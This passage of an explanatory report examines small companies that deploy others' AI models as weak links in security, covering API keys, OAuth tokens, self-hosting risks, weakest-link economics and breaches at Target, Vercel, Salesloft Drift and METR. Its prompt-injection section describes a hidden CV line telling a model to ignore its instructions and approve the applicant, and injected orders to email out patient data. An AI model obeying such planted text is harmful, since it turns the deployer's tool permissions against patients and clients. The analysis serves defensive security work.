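# Small downstream deployers as the weak link in securing capable AI models

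## What a small deployer holds and what an intruder can take

A small deployer is an organisation with little or no security staff that uses someone else's AI model in its own product or work. It might be a start-up selling a chatbot or a law office using a model to summarise contracts. The company that trains the model is the upstream provider. It can keep the model on its own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets one program call another over the internet, or it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

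Most organisations have little choice but to depend on a provider. Few have the hardware, data and engineering capacity to train and run large models, as *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of 120 studies of hosted-model security. So a model whose developer can afford a large security team is connected to the systems of many firms that have none, and an intruder who cannot break into the provider may be able to break into one of those firms. What the intruder gains depends first on what the firm keeps on its machines.

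### One request to a hosted model

An imaginary firm of eight people sells a booking assistant to dental practices. When a patient asks to move Thursday's appointment, her message goes first to the firm's server. Code there looks up her record and builds a prompt from it, her message, the earlier conversation and the firm's standing instructions, which developers call the system prompt. The firm therefore has the patient's data before the provider receives anything.

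The server then sends the prompt to the provider with an API key, a secret string that lets a program use a hosted model on the key owner's account. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, the key travels with each request as a "bearer" credential, meaning that anyone who has it can use it. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* compares it to a credit card number, because someone else can use it and the owner gets the charges. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* recommends keys that expire and describes a setting that rejects requests from unfamiliar internet addresses even when the key is valid, but someone at the firm has to turn these protections on. Revoking a key takes effect within seconds, but someone has to notice the theft first.

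Some firms add a gateway, software that stores their keys for several model providers and routes requests to them. A gateway is one kind of intermediary, a company or software package between provider and deployer that holds credentials or data for many customers. Anthropic warns that a customer who uploads a key to a third-party tool gives the tool's developer access to the account. Zhou and colleagues add that an intermediary relaying the traffic can read every prompt and answer, and that the customer cannot normally verify which model produced the answers.

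The model needs the practice's calendar to move the appointment, but it cannot open the calendar itself. In the usual arrangement, described in Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model returns a structured request that specifies a tool and its inputs. The deployer's code runs the operation, such as a database query or a file write, and sends the result back in a new request. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason. A model that works in this loop, choosing each step based on the last result, is an agent. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, but most tool traffic goes to code that the customer wrote and runs. The deployer therefore holds most of the permissions to read and change things in the world.

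For the calendar, the firm would typically hold an OAuth token from each dental practice, so a firm serving 200 practices would have tokens for 200 calendars on its server. An OAuth token lets one service act in a user's account on another without the user's password. Before such tokens existed, the outside service had to store the password, often as plain text, and the user could not cut off one service without changing the password for all of them. Under *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), a token is good for a defined scope and period, and sometimes comes with a second "refresh" token that can be used to obtain new ones. These restrictions limit what a thief can do with a stolen token, but the common kind, a bearer token, works for whoever presents it (Jones and Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage*).

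### Prompt injection

An attacker can also misuse these permissions without stealing any secret, through prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of the deployer's. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may follow it.

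The weakness arises because a language model receives commands and data as a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. Databases can keep the two apart, and programmers have used that separation to prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands through a web form. David C thinks there is a good chance that language models will never have an equivalent fix, and advises designers to limit the damage instead. In the worst case, an attacker who controls the text can do whatever the model's tools allow. For the booking assistant, this could mean one calendar entry or every patient's records, depending on how the firm wrote its tools. He thinks a model handling an outsider's text should have no more privileges than that outsider.

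Filters for suspicious phrases offer little protection because an attacker can keep rewording a request. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that con artists use on people.

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though the two can overlap. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses "jailbreak" for getting a model to break its safety policies and "prompt injection" for getting it to treat an attacker's content as instructions. An injected instruction to email out a patient list may not violate any of the provider's content rules, since sending email is an ordinary task for an assistant.

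### The same request on the firm's own machine

The firm could instead self-host, which means downloading an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can have, and running it on a rented server. The firm still combines the patient's message, her record and the prompt, but now sends them to a program on that server. It no longer has a provider's API key to hold or a provider's bill to pay. Privacy improves in one respect, because the patient's record no longer goes to the provider. The firm still holds the OAuth tokens, and the tool permissions are unchanged.

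The firm also has to control who can reach the model, keep logs and install updates, all of which the provider used to do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list exposed endpoints (model servers that strangers can reach) and weak monitoring among the typical failures at this stage. They list tampered weights and unsafe loading code among the risks of the download itself. Zhou and colleagues report that one scan of Hugging Face, the main public library of models, found 91 malicious models that run hidden code when a user loads them.

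A downloaded model may also depend on other models and software libraries. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, traced the components of 3,859 applications on Hugging Face and identified 8,862 software libraries. They found that 42.8% of models relied on other models, and that some applications depended on more than 20 libraries, many with critical known flaws. Many uploads to Hugging Face are demonstrations, so these figures are weak evidence of how careful a paying business would be, but they give a sense of how much of other people's code a self-hosting firm has to trust.

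### What the provider does to prevent misuse

Upstream providers place several safeguards between a capable model and people who would misuse it. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models, screen inputs and outputs. Account monitoring looks for signs of abuse across many requests, identity checks establish who is behind an account, and spending limits cap its use. Providers can also close accounts that break their terms of use, which in OpenAI's case forbid sharing API keys. Only refusal training is part of the weights and comes with a downloaded model, and anyone who holds the weights can train it away. The other safeguards depend on the provider's own systems or its relationship with the customer. Customers cannot easily build substitutes. Zhou and colleagues assessed 50 published defences and found that 30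 needed the provider to implement them.

### Who gets hurt

A break-in at the booking firm could leave it with a large bill. Security researchers use the word LLMjacking for stealing access to AI models and using or reselling it while the victim pays. OpenAI warns that a stolen key can also lead to data loss and use up the monthly quota, which would interrupt the firm's service. A spending limit roughly caps the bill, but only if the customer chooses hard enforcement, because an alert alone doesn't stop traffic.

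An intruder could also harm the firm's customers and partners by reading patients' records or getting into dental practices' calendars. Most of this harm has little to do with the model's API key. The valuable targets here are the database and the OAuth tokens, which a thief could exploit without calling the model.

Outsiders who have never dealt with the firm also suffer if the thief, or someone who buys from the thief, uses a capable model for fraud or cyberattacks. Zhou and colleagues cite a study that found 212 malicious services in underground markets. These services either used jailbreaks on public model APIs or ran uncensored models, but the count doesn't show how many relied on stolen access. The harm to outsiders depends partly on what the thief could have had anyway. Breaking into a server that runs an unmodified open-weight model gives the thief free computing power, but anyone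 can download the model for free. A key to a stronger, closed model may give the thief abilities that no downloadable model has.

A small deployer pays its own costs from a breach and bears part of its customers' losses through lawsuits and lost business. It bears almost none of the harm to outsiders, which affects how much security it will buy.

### The economics of the weakest link

Economists treat shared security as a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they contributed to it. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that contributions to a public good need not simply add up, as was usually assumed. Hal Varian's 2004 book chapter *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied the idea to computer systems and illustrated it with a city's defences. If the strength of a single wall depends on the builders' combined work, the city's safety depends on total effort. If the wall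 varies in height and attackers come over at the lowest point, safety depends on the weakest link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the best single effort, or "best shot".

In Varian's model, each party *i* chooses an effort *xᵢ*, pays *cᵢ* for each unit of it, and receives *vᵢ* if the system holds. In the weakest-link case with two parties, the probability *P* that the system holds depends on the smaller effort, so party *i* expects

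P(min(x₁, x₂)) · vᵢ − cᵢ · xᵢ

*P* rises with effort, but at a diminishing rate. Each party wants to add effort until P′(x) = cᵢ/vᵢ, where the benefit to that party of a little more effort equals its cost. Neither gains by exceeding the other's effort, so the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for both. (Lower levels can also be stable if each party expects the other to do little.) If the two parties acted as one, they would add effort until P′(x) = (c₁ + c₂)/(v₁ + v₂), which accounts for what both stand to lose.

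An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Let P(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ, and let effort cost each side 1 per unit. The small deployer stands to lose 10 in a break-in, and its large partner stands to lose 990. The deployer stops adding effort when the chance of failure falls to 10%. The partner would go on to about 0.1%, but its extra effort achieves nothing while the deployer's stays low. The best level for the two together is 2/1,000, or 0.2%. The deployer's choice minimizes its own combined cost and expected loss, but the risk it accepts is fifty times too high for the pair because 99% of the loss falls on its partner.

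The model does not imply that small firms are careless. Varian also shows that when all the parties are identical, each chooses the socially best effort in the weakest-link case, however many there are. Effort falls short when the parties differ, and the shortfall grows with their number, since a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom security is unusually expensive. Size matters here only if small firms have less at stake or pay more for the same protection. A large firm with the same ratio of benefit to cost would behave the same way. As a remedy, Varian suggests a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and a party that falls short of it pays for the other's losses.

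Numbers matter in a simpler way too, whatever anyone's incentives. Suppose 1,000 deployers each have a 0.5% chance of a break-in in a given year, independently of one another. The 0.5% is purely for illustration. The chance that at least one of them falls is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

and on average five will fall each year. Better security at each firm lowers this figure only slowly. At 0.1% per firm the chance is still 63%, and to get it down to 10% each firm would need a yearly risk of about 0.01%, nearly fifty times lower than at the start. Varian's identical firms would not escape this arithmetic: his *P* describes the system as a whole, whereas here each firm has its own separate chance of bad luck.

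Independence is a strong assumption. If all 1,000 firms used the same gateway and the whole 0.5% risk came from it, the chance of any break-in would be 0.5% a year, but one break-in would expose all 1,000 firms. The average would still be five firms exposed a year.

The 99% figure fits an attacker who wants access to any capable model, no matter whose, and can try one firm after another until one attempt succeeds. Even then, the figure covers only break-ins, not successful misuse. If the provider quickly notices a stolen key and disables it, that acts as a second defense, and the situation looks more like the best-shot case. A firm that hosts its own model doesn't have this second defense unless it builds one itself.

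The 99% figure is badly misleading for an attacker who wants the records of one particular dental practice. Most of the 1,000 firms hold nothing of interest to that attacker, and the only relevant targets are the practice and the organisations with access to its systems. If ten suppliers have that access, and each of the eleven organisations faces the same 0.5% risk, the chance that at least one is breached in a year is about 5%, which is still roughly eleven times the risk to the practice alone.

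## Target, 2013: a heating contractor's password

The best-known break-in through a small supplier happened at Target, one of the largest US retailers, in November and December 2013. Most of this account comes from the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's majority staff wrote it about three months after the news broke, before Target had published any forensic findings. They worked from press reports, testimony and security companies' analyses, so parts of the story rest on unnamed sources.

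### From the contractor to the tills

Fazio Mechanical Services, a small refrigeration and heating contractor in Sharpsburg, Pennsylvania, had remote access to Target's network for electronic billing, contracts and project management. In a statement that the blogger Dissent (2014) reposted in *Statement on Target data breach by HVAC vendor Fazio Mechanical Services*, the company denied that it remotely monitored or controlled any heating, cooling or refrigeration at Target.

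At least two months before the breach, attackers reportedly sent Fazio emails carrying malware and stole its credentials for Target's network. Sources told the security journalist Brian Krebs that the malware was Citadel, a password-stealing program, but nobody had confirmed it. Investigators told Krebs that Fazio was using the free version of an anti-malware program. That version doesn't scan in real time, and its maker intends it only for individual consumers.

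The stolen credentials were probably for Ariba, Target's external billing system. A former member of Target's security team thought Fazio would have had an account there. A password alone may have been enough to log in, since a former vendor manager at Target said the company rarely asked low-level contractors for a second factor, such as a code sent to a phone.

The attackers entered Target's internal network on November 12, according to the New York Times. Between November 15 and 28 they put malware on a few tills, and by November 30 they had infected most of Target's tills. The malware copied card data from each till's memory, where the data was unencrypted before the till sent it to the payment processor. The basic version of the malware sold for around $2,000 on criminal forums. A McAfee executive called it "absolutely unsophisticated and uninteresting", while an official at the Department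 of Homeland Security called it "incredibly sophisticated".

On November 30 the attackers also installed malware on a Target server to send out the stolen data. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Target's intrusion-detection software, made by FireEye, raised an urgent alert each time the attackers installed a version of this malware, including two updates around midnight on December 2. Target's antivirus software had flagged the same server around November 28. The security team did not respond to the FireEye alerts, and it had not allowed the FireEye software to delete malware automatically.

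The attackers began sending data out of Target's network on December 2 and took 11 gigabytes over the next two weeks. They sent it during busy shopping hours, presumably to hide it among other traffic. Target executives testified that they knew nothing of the breach until the Department of Justice contacted them on December 12. The company publicly confirmed on December 19 that the breach had exposed about 40 million credit and debit card accounts. In January it added that the thieves had also taken names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses for up to 70 million customers. The committee's figure of "as many as 110 million" customers is an upper limit because it adds the two groups together, and many people may have been in both.

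### The gap in the account

The biggest gap in the account is how the attackers got from the billing system to the tills. The committee's staff found only partial explanations. The former security employee thought the supplier portal was probably not fully isolated from the rest of the network. Krebs and the security company Dell SecureWorks suggested the attackers had used a default account belonging to an IT management program, but it was unclear how they would have found the password. The staff thought the attackers were probably no longer using Fazio's credentials by the time they moved through the network. It was also unclear how they reached the separate set of 70 million customer records.

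It is still reasonable to infer that Target had not separated its systems properly. If the attackers got in with a contractor's billing credentials and reached the tills, some path connected the two. This inference depends on the Fazio story being right about how they got in. That story was well reported, but in March 2014 it still came from journalists' sources and not from a published investigation.

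### What Fazio and Target each got wrong

The "kill chain" in the title of the committee's report is a model that researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. It divides an intrusion into seven steps, from researching the victim to carrying out the theft. A defender can stop the intrusion by blocking any one step, because the attacker has to complete all seven.

Fazio had a chance to stop only the early steps, by paying for software that scanned for malware in real time and training its staff to recognise malicious emails. Target had many more chances. It could have published less about its suppliers online, required a second factor at login, kept the billing system apart from the tills, removed default accounts and restricted where its servers could send files.

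The missed alerts seem the most serious of these failures, because they came after Fazio's part was over. The first FireEye alerts went off two days before any data left the network. A prompt response could have kept the card numbers inside Target, even after the contractor had lost its password and the attackers had reached the tills. But the alert had only a generic label, "malware.binary", and the committee's staff accept that people who see many such warnings might take one for a false alarm.

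The weakest-link model therefore fits the break-in better than the theft, which Target could have prevented on its own. Target had not obviously neglected security. It had firewalls and several detection systems, and in September 2013 it was certified as compliant with the payment card industry's security standard. That standard required two-factor login for remote access to payment networks, but the billing system was not technically part of the payment network, so compliance gave little protection against an attacker who started there.

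The small heating contractor lost the password, but Target decided which systems the password could access and whether to investigate the alarms. Responsibility is divided similarly in the AI cases, including the 2026 breach at the cloud company Vercel, which began with access tokens taken from an AI start-up.

### How often a third party is involved

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) is the usual source for how often breaches involve a third party, as Target's did. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Third parties played a part in 48% of them, up from 30% a year earlier. The year before that, the figure was 15%, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

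These numbers are weaker evidence that suppliers are the weak point than they look, because Verizon defines third-party involvement very broadly. The definition covers suppliers with a connection into the victim's network (Verizon's example is Target) and suppliers that store the victim's data. It also covers most cases in which attackers exploit a flaw in a vendor's software, even if the victim runs that software on its own machines. Such flaws were the most common way in, at 31% of breaches that did not begin with an error or insider misuse, so they probably account for much of the 48%. The vendor in those cases may be far larger than the victim, and the 48% figure does not show how often the third party was a firm like Fazio.

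Part of the growth may also come from changes in how Verizon collects its data. For the 2026 edition, it added contributors and gathered more records in bulk from large, publicly known extortion and espionage campaigns. A campaign through a shared supplier can add many victims to the count at once. In one campaign Verizon describes, attackers stole customers' OAuth tokens from Salesloft Drift, an add-on for the Salesforce customer database, and used them to take the customers' Salesforce data. Verizon does not claim that its sample represents all breaches.

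The breakdown by size is even harder to interpret. Verizon counts 7,153 breaches at organisations with up to 1,000 employees, 466 at larger ones and 15,006 at organisations of unknown size. Small organisations make up 94% of the victims whose size is known, but most organisations are small. These counts don't show which group runs the higher risk, because they don't include how many organisations of each size could have been breached.

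The breaches where the victim's size is known also look unrepresentative. Verizon attributes essentially all of the small-firm breaches to outsiders seeking money, whereas insiders appear in 12% of breaches overall. My best guess is that Verizon learns a victim's size mainly in ransomware cases.

Third parties were involved in 55% of the small-firm breaches, but in those cases attackers reached the small firm through a supplier, whereas Fazio was the supplier through which attackers reached Target. The limit of 1,000 employees for small firms also includes many companies with a full security team.

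Verizon's data on suppliers' cloud accounts is closer to the Target case. Only 23% of the third-party organisations had fully fixed missing or badly configured multi-factor login. Resolving half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months. Verizon does not split these results by organisation size.

### Security capacity by firm size

The UK government has better evidence on size, because it surveys firms whether or not they have had a breach. The research company Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 for the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office.

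| | Micro (1–9 staff) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses surveyed | 1,154 | 507 | 296 | 155 |
| Gave staff security training in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Have a formal security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Use an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
| Formally review immediate suppliers' security risks | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
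| Identified a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |

Ipsos asked to speak to the person most responsible for cyber security. In micro businesses, 3% of respondents worked in IT, 22% were chief executives and 16% were owners. In small businesses, respondents were most often office managers (26%). In large businesses, 39% were IT directors or other IT staff. These figures describe who answered the survey, so they may understate how many large firms employ a specialist.

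Many smaller firms make up for this by hiring an outside provider. The provider can supply expertise they could not afford in-house, including overnight monitoring, but hiring it can also give one more company access to their systems.

Target's side of the failure is common too. About half of large businesses do not formally review the risks from their immediate suppliers, although the sample included only 155 large firms, so the 48% figure could be off by about eight points either way. Pressure on suppliers seems to be growing, as 41% of large businesses now require them to hold some security certification, up from 21% a year earlier. But requirements are easy to waive. One medium-sized retail or wholesale business adopted a new customer database even though an interviewee there had pointed out that it did not support multi-factor login.

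Among all businesses, 21% had adopted some AI tools, compared with 39% of medium and 45% of large ones. DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* notes that micro and small firms make up the overwhelming majority of businesses, so their combined adoption rate must be close to 21%. They adopt AI less often than large firms but still account for most adopters, who would number roughly 300,000 on the survey's population estimates. Among businesses using, adopting or considering AI, 24% had security practices for it, 38% planned to introduce some within a year and 31% had no such plans. A business that had "adopted some AI tools" could be an accountant who drafts letters with a chatbot or a start-up holding access tokens for hundreds of clients, so it is impossible to tell from the survey how many firms are in the start-up's position.

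The question behind the last row of the table includes attacks that failed, and 51% of the businesses that reported anything had experienced only phishing, so the higher figure for large firms may not mean that small firms are more secure. Smaller firms may also notice fewer of the attacks on them. The survey leaves out sole traders, who may include some of the smallest AI vendors.

The cost figures also cover only losses to the business answering the survey, which limits their use for cases like Target's. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0, but a contractor in Fazio's position could truthfully report one malicious email and no direct loss, even if the email had led to the theft of 40 million card numbers from a customer.

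## Context.ai and Vercel, 2026: access tokens taken from an AI start-up

In April 2026 Vercel, a cloud company that hosts websites and applications for software developers, announced that an intruder had read some of its customers' secrets. The intruder had come in through Context.ai, a small AI start-up. One Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai's product, but the start-up was not a supplier to Vercel, whereas Target's heating contractor had a contract with Target.

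### From the start-up to Vercel's customers

In June 2025, Context.ai released AI Office Suite, a self-service workspace where AI agents made documents, spreadsheets and presentations. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), one feature also let the agents act in a user's other applications, using OAuth tokens the company held. In March 2026, the company found an intruder in its account at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, told the one customer it had identified as affected, and shut the environment down. It did not learn until April, after hearing from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' tokens.

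The usual account of how the intruder got into Context.ai comes from one outside company, Hudson Rock, which sells alerts about stolen logins. Its report, *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai*, traces the break-in to February 2026, when Lumma, an infostealer (malware that copies saved passwords and login sessions), infected a Context.ai employee's computer. The browser history showed the employee downloading cheats for the game Roblox, a common source of such malware. The stolen logins covered Google Workspace and three developer services, but the published list does not mention AWS, so it does not explain how the intruder reached AWS.

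Hudson Rock calls the infection the "likely" origin, partly because it has no record of another infection at Context.ai. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) marks the infection as confirmed and cites Hudson Rock, a news report and Context.ai's statement. But the news report, CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*, credits Hudson Rock for the finding, and Context.ai's statement does not mention malware. The infection is plausible, but Hudson Rock is the only source for it.

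The rest of the attack is better established, because both Context.ai and Vercel describe it. Vercel's security bulletin (2026) reports that the intruder took over the employee's account in Google Workspace, Google's email, file and calendar service for organisations, then got into the employee's Vercel account and one of Vercel's internal environments. Trend Micro puts the Workspace takeover in March, though neither Context.ai nor Vercel has given a date. Vercel has not explained how the intruder got from the employee's Google account into its internal systems.

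Once inside, the intruder listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, the settings that a hosting platform passes to a program when it runs. Developers often keep database passwords, payment keys and AI providers' API keys there. Vercel let customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which stopped anyone from reading it back later, but they had to mark each one individually. Vercel encrypted the other variables in storage, but its systems would decrypt them for an account with the right access. Some reports imprecisely describe these variables as unencrypted.

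Vercel first reported that a "limited subset" of customers was affected, and later added a small number of accounts, but it did not publish a total. It found no tampering with the software packages it publishes, and it closed the incident on 16 October. Someone using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters offered to sell Vercel's source code, databases and access keys. CyberScoop reported that a Google threat analyst had said on LinkedIn that the seller was probably an imposter, so the offer is poor evidence of what the intruder took.

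One Vercel customer's report suggests that a model key was among the losses. Andrey Zagoruiko wrote that OpenAI had warned him on 10 April about a leaked API key that had never existed outside Vercel. Trend Micro treats this as a single unverified report and notes that OpenAI usually sends such warnings when a key turns up somewhere public. If he was right, OpenAI noticed the leak nine days before Vercel announced the breach, though this doesn't prove that Vercel knew by then.

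Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said he strongly suspected that AI had "significantly accelerated" the attackers, citing their speed and their knowledge of Vercel's systems. An ordinary script can also list variables quickly, and Vercel has not published evidence showing whether AI or a script accounts for the speed.

### Why the token was enough

When a user connects an application to a Google account, the application sends the user to a Google page. Google checks the password and any second factor there, then shows a consent screen listing the permissions, or scopes, that the application requests. If the user agrees, Google gives the application a short-lived code, which the application's server exchanges for tokens. The server then presents a token each time it reads a file or sends an email, and Google checks the token without asking the user to log in again.

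A thief with the token therefore doesn't need to log in, because the employee already passed the password and second-factor checks when granting access. An agent that works while its user is asleep depends on this arrangement, since nobody is there to enter a code from a phone.

Google's access tokens usually expire after about an hour, so an intruder who wants access for longer needs the longer-lived refresh token. Under the OAuth standard, an application that runs on a server normally has to prove its identity when it uses a refresh token. This requirement protects users if only the tokens leak, but much less if the intruder is inside the application's cloud account, where the credentials it uses to prove its identity may also be stored. Neither company has said exactly what the intruder took.

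Changing the password gives only limited protection against stolen OAuth tokens. Trend Micro lists survival of password changes among the general dangers of such tokens, but Google cancels some of its tokens when a password changes. Under a policy announced in Google's *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016), a password change cancels tokens that give access to Gmail. Google had planned to cover a broader set of permissions but dropped the plan for its business customers. Where the policy applies, a password change cancels refresh tokens as well as access tokens, according to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. This protection depends on someone changing the password, and the employee had no reason to do so.

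### How one employee's grant reached the whole company

According to Context.ai, the employee signed up with a Vercel work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Such a grant covers only the data of the user who makes it, not every mailbox at the company. But an employee's account contains company email and shared files, and it often serves as the login for other systems. Through steps that remain undisclosed, the intruder got from the employee's account to a Vercel environment from which they could read customers' variables.

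Vercel's customers had no say in this, and most had probably never heard of Context.ai. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the incident a double supply-chain attack, because the intruder used Context.ai to reach Vercel and then Vercel to reach its customers. Trend Micro estimates that a Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects might keep 500 to 1,500 on the platform. Many of Vercel's customers would themselves be small deployers, such as the booking firm with its one model key.

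Vercel warned that the compromise of Context.ai's Google application could affect the application's hundreds of users across many organisations. No other organisation has been publicly linked to a breach on the scale of Vercel's, which suggests that the damage from the token theft depended a good deal on what each user's account could access.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

The Salesloft Drift theft, one of the campaigns Verizon describes, came eight months earlier and involved a vendor with many more business customers than Context.ai. Salesloft, an established sales-software company, owned Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Customers connected Drift to their Salesforce databases, and Salesloft held a token for each connection.

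Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. They used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts from about 8 to 18 August. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The number of confirmed thefts may be lower.

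Salesloft first alerted customers on 20 August, asking them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens. It did not tell them that the tokens had been stolen, as Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out. Google made the theft public on 26 August and said the intruders had not used a flaw in Salesforce. The intruders had also used tokens from Drift's email feature to enter a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August. Google then cancelled the affected tokens and disabled the connection, and Salesforce and Salesloft also cancelled Drift's tokens, according to Wiz.

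As with the 1,000 firms sharing a gateway, one break-in at the intermediary exposed hundreds of customers. A platform can cancel all of a vendor's tokens at once, but it has to know about the theft first. In both cases, the vendor's customers found out after the damage was done.

Unlike Vercel, Salesloft's customers had deliberately connected Drift to Salesforce, as part of a product they had bought. A rule against unapproved applications would not have stopped the theft, because most of them had approved Drift.

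### Who could have stopped the Vercel breach

CyberScoop noted that Vercel and Context.ai each put at least some of the blame on the other. Both have a case.

Context.ai's response in March missed the most important damage, which was the theft of the tokens. Shutting down a server does not cancel tokens already copied from it. If the company had assumed the tokens were stolen and cancelled every one the application held, the intruder would have lost that route into Google accounts. The dates are too vague to tell whether the intruder had already got too far for this to save Vercel. Hudson Rock says it had the stolen logins more than a month before the announcement, and that revoking them immediately would have prevented the whole attack. That seems right if the infection was how the intruder got in, but Hudson Rock has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells the service that would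 have raised the alarm.

The employee made a mistake by using a work account for a consumer product and granting it full access. Still, the product's selling point was that its agents could act in other applications, and it is hard to expect employees to judge a start-up's cloud security from a consent screen. The head of an identity-management company writes that nobody reads these screens (Kaczorowski, 2026, *The wrong way to block "Sign in with Google"*). The FBI has warned about consent phishing, in which criminals use the screens to trick people into approving a malicious application (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Clicking 'Allow' on a Google and Microsoft permission screens could give hackers*). But Context.ai's application was genuine when the employee approved it, so learning to spot fakes would not have helped.

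Vercel had the most opportunities to prevent or limit the breach. It apparently let an employee grant broad access without review, and there was some path from that employee's account to customers' secrets. It also made variables readable by default rather than "sensitive". If "sensitive" had been the default, the intruder might have reached the same environment but found far less to take, since there is no sign that the sensitive variables leaked.

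Rauch's later findings make Vercel's default look worse, because they indicate that Context.ai was one of several ways to reach the variables the default left readable. After searching nearly a petabyte of logs, he said the attackers had been active beyond Context.ai and were apparently spreading malware to find keys to Vercel accounts and other services. Once they had such keys, they again went through the variables not marked sensitive, according to CyberScoop's *Vercel attack fallout expands to more customers and third-party systems*.

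In late April, Vercel's command-line tool began treating new variables for live and preview sites as sensitive unless the developer opted out, according to the release notes copied in NewReleases' *github vercel/vercel vercel@51.8.0*. Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types* describes a later change, which replaced the optional setting with a choice between "Config", which remains readable, and "Secret", which does not.

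Google shares some responsibility because Workspace is permissive by default. According to Google's help page, unless an administrator changes the default setting, users can sign in to any outside application, and the application can ask for unrestricted access to that user's data. Context.ai's statement suggests that Vercel's settings were similarly permissive, but Vercel has not said what they were.

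### Is OAuth itself at fault?

Some people mainly blame the design. Munish Walther-Puri, a security specialist at the consultancy TPO Group, told CyberScoop that "OAuth turned a productivity app into a backdoor." Arcade, which sells authorisation software for AI agents, blames the combination of a shared cloud environment that held long-lived tokens for many customers and a consent process that accepted "Allow All". On this view, any popular agent product will end up with a store of tokens worth stealing, however careful its users are.

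Vercel has come to a similar conclusion about long-lived tokens. *The end of credential sprawl for agents* (Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko, 2026) presents a Vercel product that issues short-lived tokens for a particular task, so that an application holds no permanent credential that could be stolen. A thief would have little time to use a copied token, but an intruder who stayed inside the application could presumably keep requesting new ones. The customer also now has to trust Vercel to issue the tokens.

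Vercel's administrators could already have blocked the grant. Five years before the breach, Google (2021) introduced a setting that denies all outside applications access to Workspace data. A less strict setting allows only applications that request no more than a user's name, email address and profile picture. Administrators can also restrict only high-risk permissions, such as sending mail or deleting files. According to Google, restricting a service cancels existing tokens for applications the administrator has not trusted, so Vercel could have undone the employee's grant months later. Blocked users could still ask an administrator for approval, through the feature described in Google's *Approval workflow for enterprise users to request access to unconfigured apps* (2025).

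This reply is convincing against Vercel, which had a security team that could have reviewed requests and was guarding other companies' secrets. It is much less convincing against a firm of eight people. Kaczorowski argues that users who hit a block tend to sign up with a password or a personal email address instead, and then the company doesn't know which applications they use. She recommends keeping the permissive default unless someone has time to review blocked applications. That is sensible advice for a small firm, but it means the firms least able to judge a vendor will continue to grant access most freely.

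The reply also fails for Salesloft Drift, where administrators wanted the connection. Narrower permissions and shorter-lived tokens, both of which OAuth allows, would have helped there. The fault seems to lie less in OAuth than in products that request full access and platforms that allow this by default.

In late November 2026, Google announced new controls on how AI assistants access Gmail and its other work applications, and business customers and developers complained that the controls could make agents harder to build, according to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*. The controls take effect on 1 February 2027, according to Gerke's *Google zieht die Zügel an*.

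## METR, 2026: a stolen API key and the trade in model access

In March 2026, a thief broke into a server belonging to a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. As far as METR could establish, the thief took only an API key. The thief then used the key to run up about $600,000 worth of AI model usage. In the Target and Vercel breaches, by contrast, the intruders took card numbers and customers' secrets, and model keys were at most a by-product.

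METR is an atypical small deployer. It tests some models before their developers release them, so it has more to protect than most customers, and it already held a certificate for its security controls. But it hired a security lead only after this theft and a second incident in May. Nearly everything known about the two incidents comes from a post METR published on 31 August (METR, 2026). Several AI companies saw the post before publication, and METR made minor wording changes after their comments.

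### An application that let everyone in

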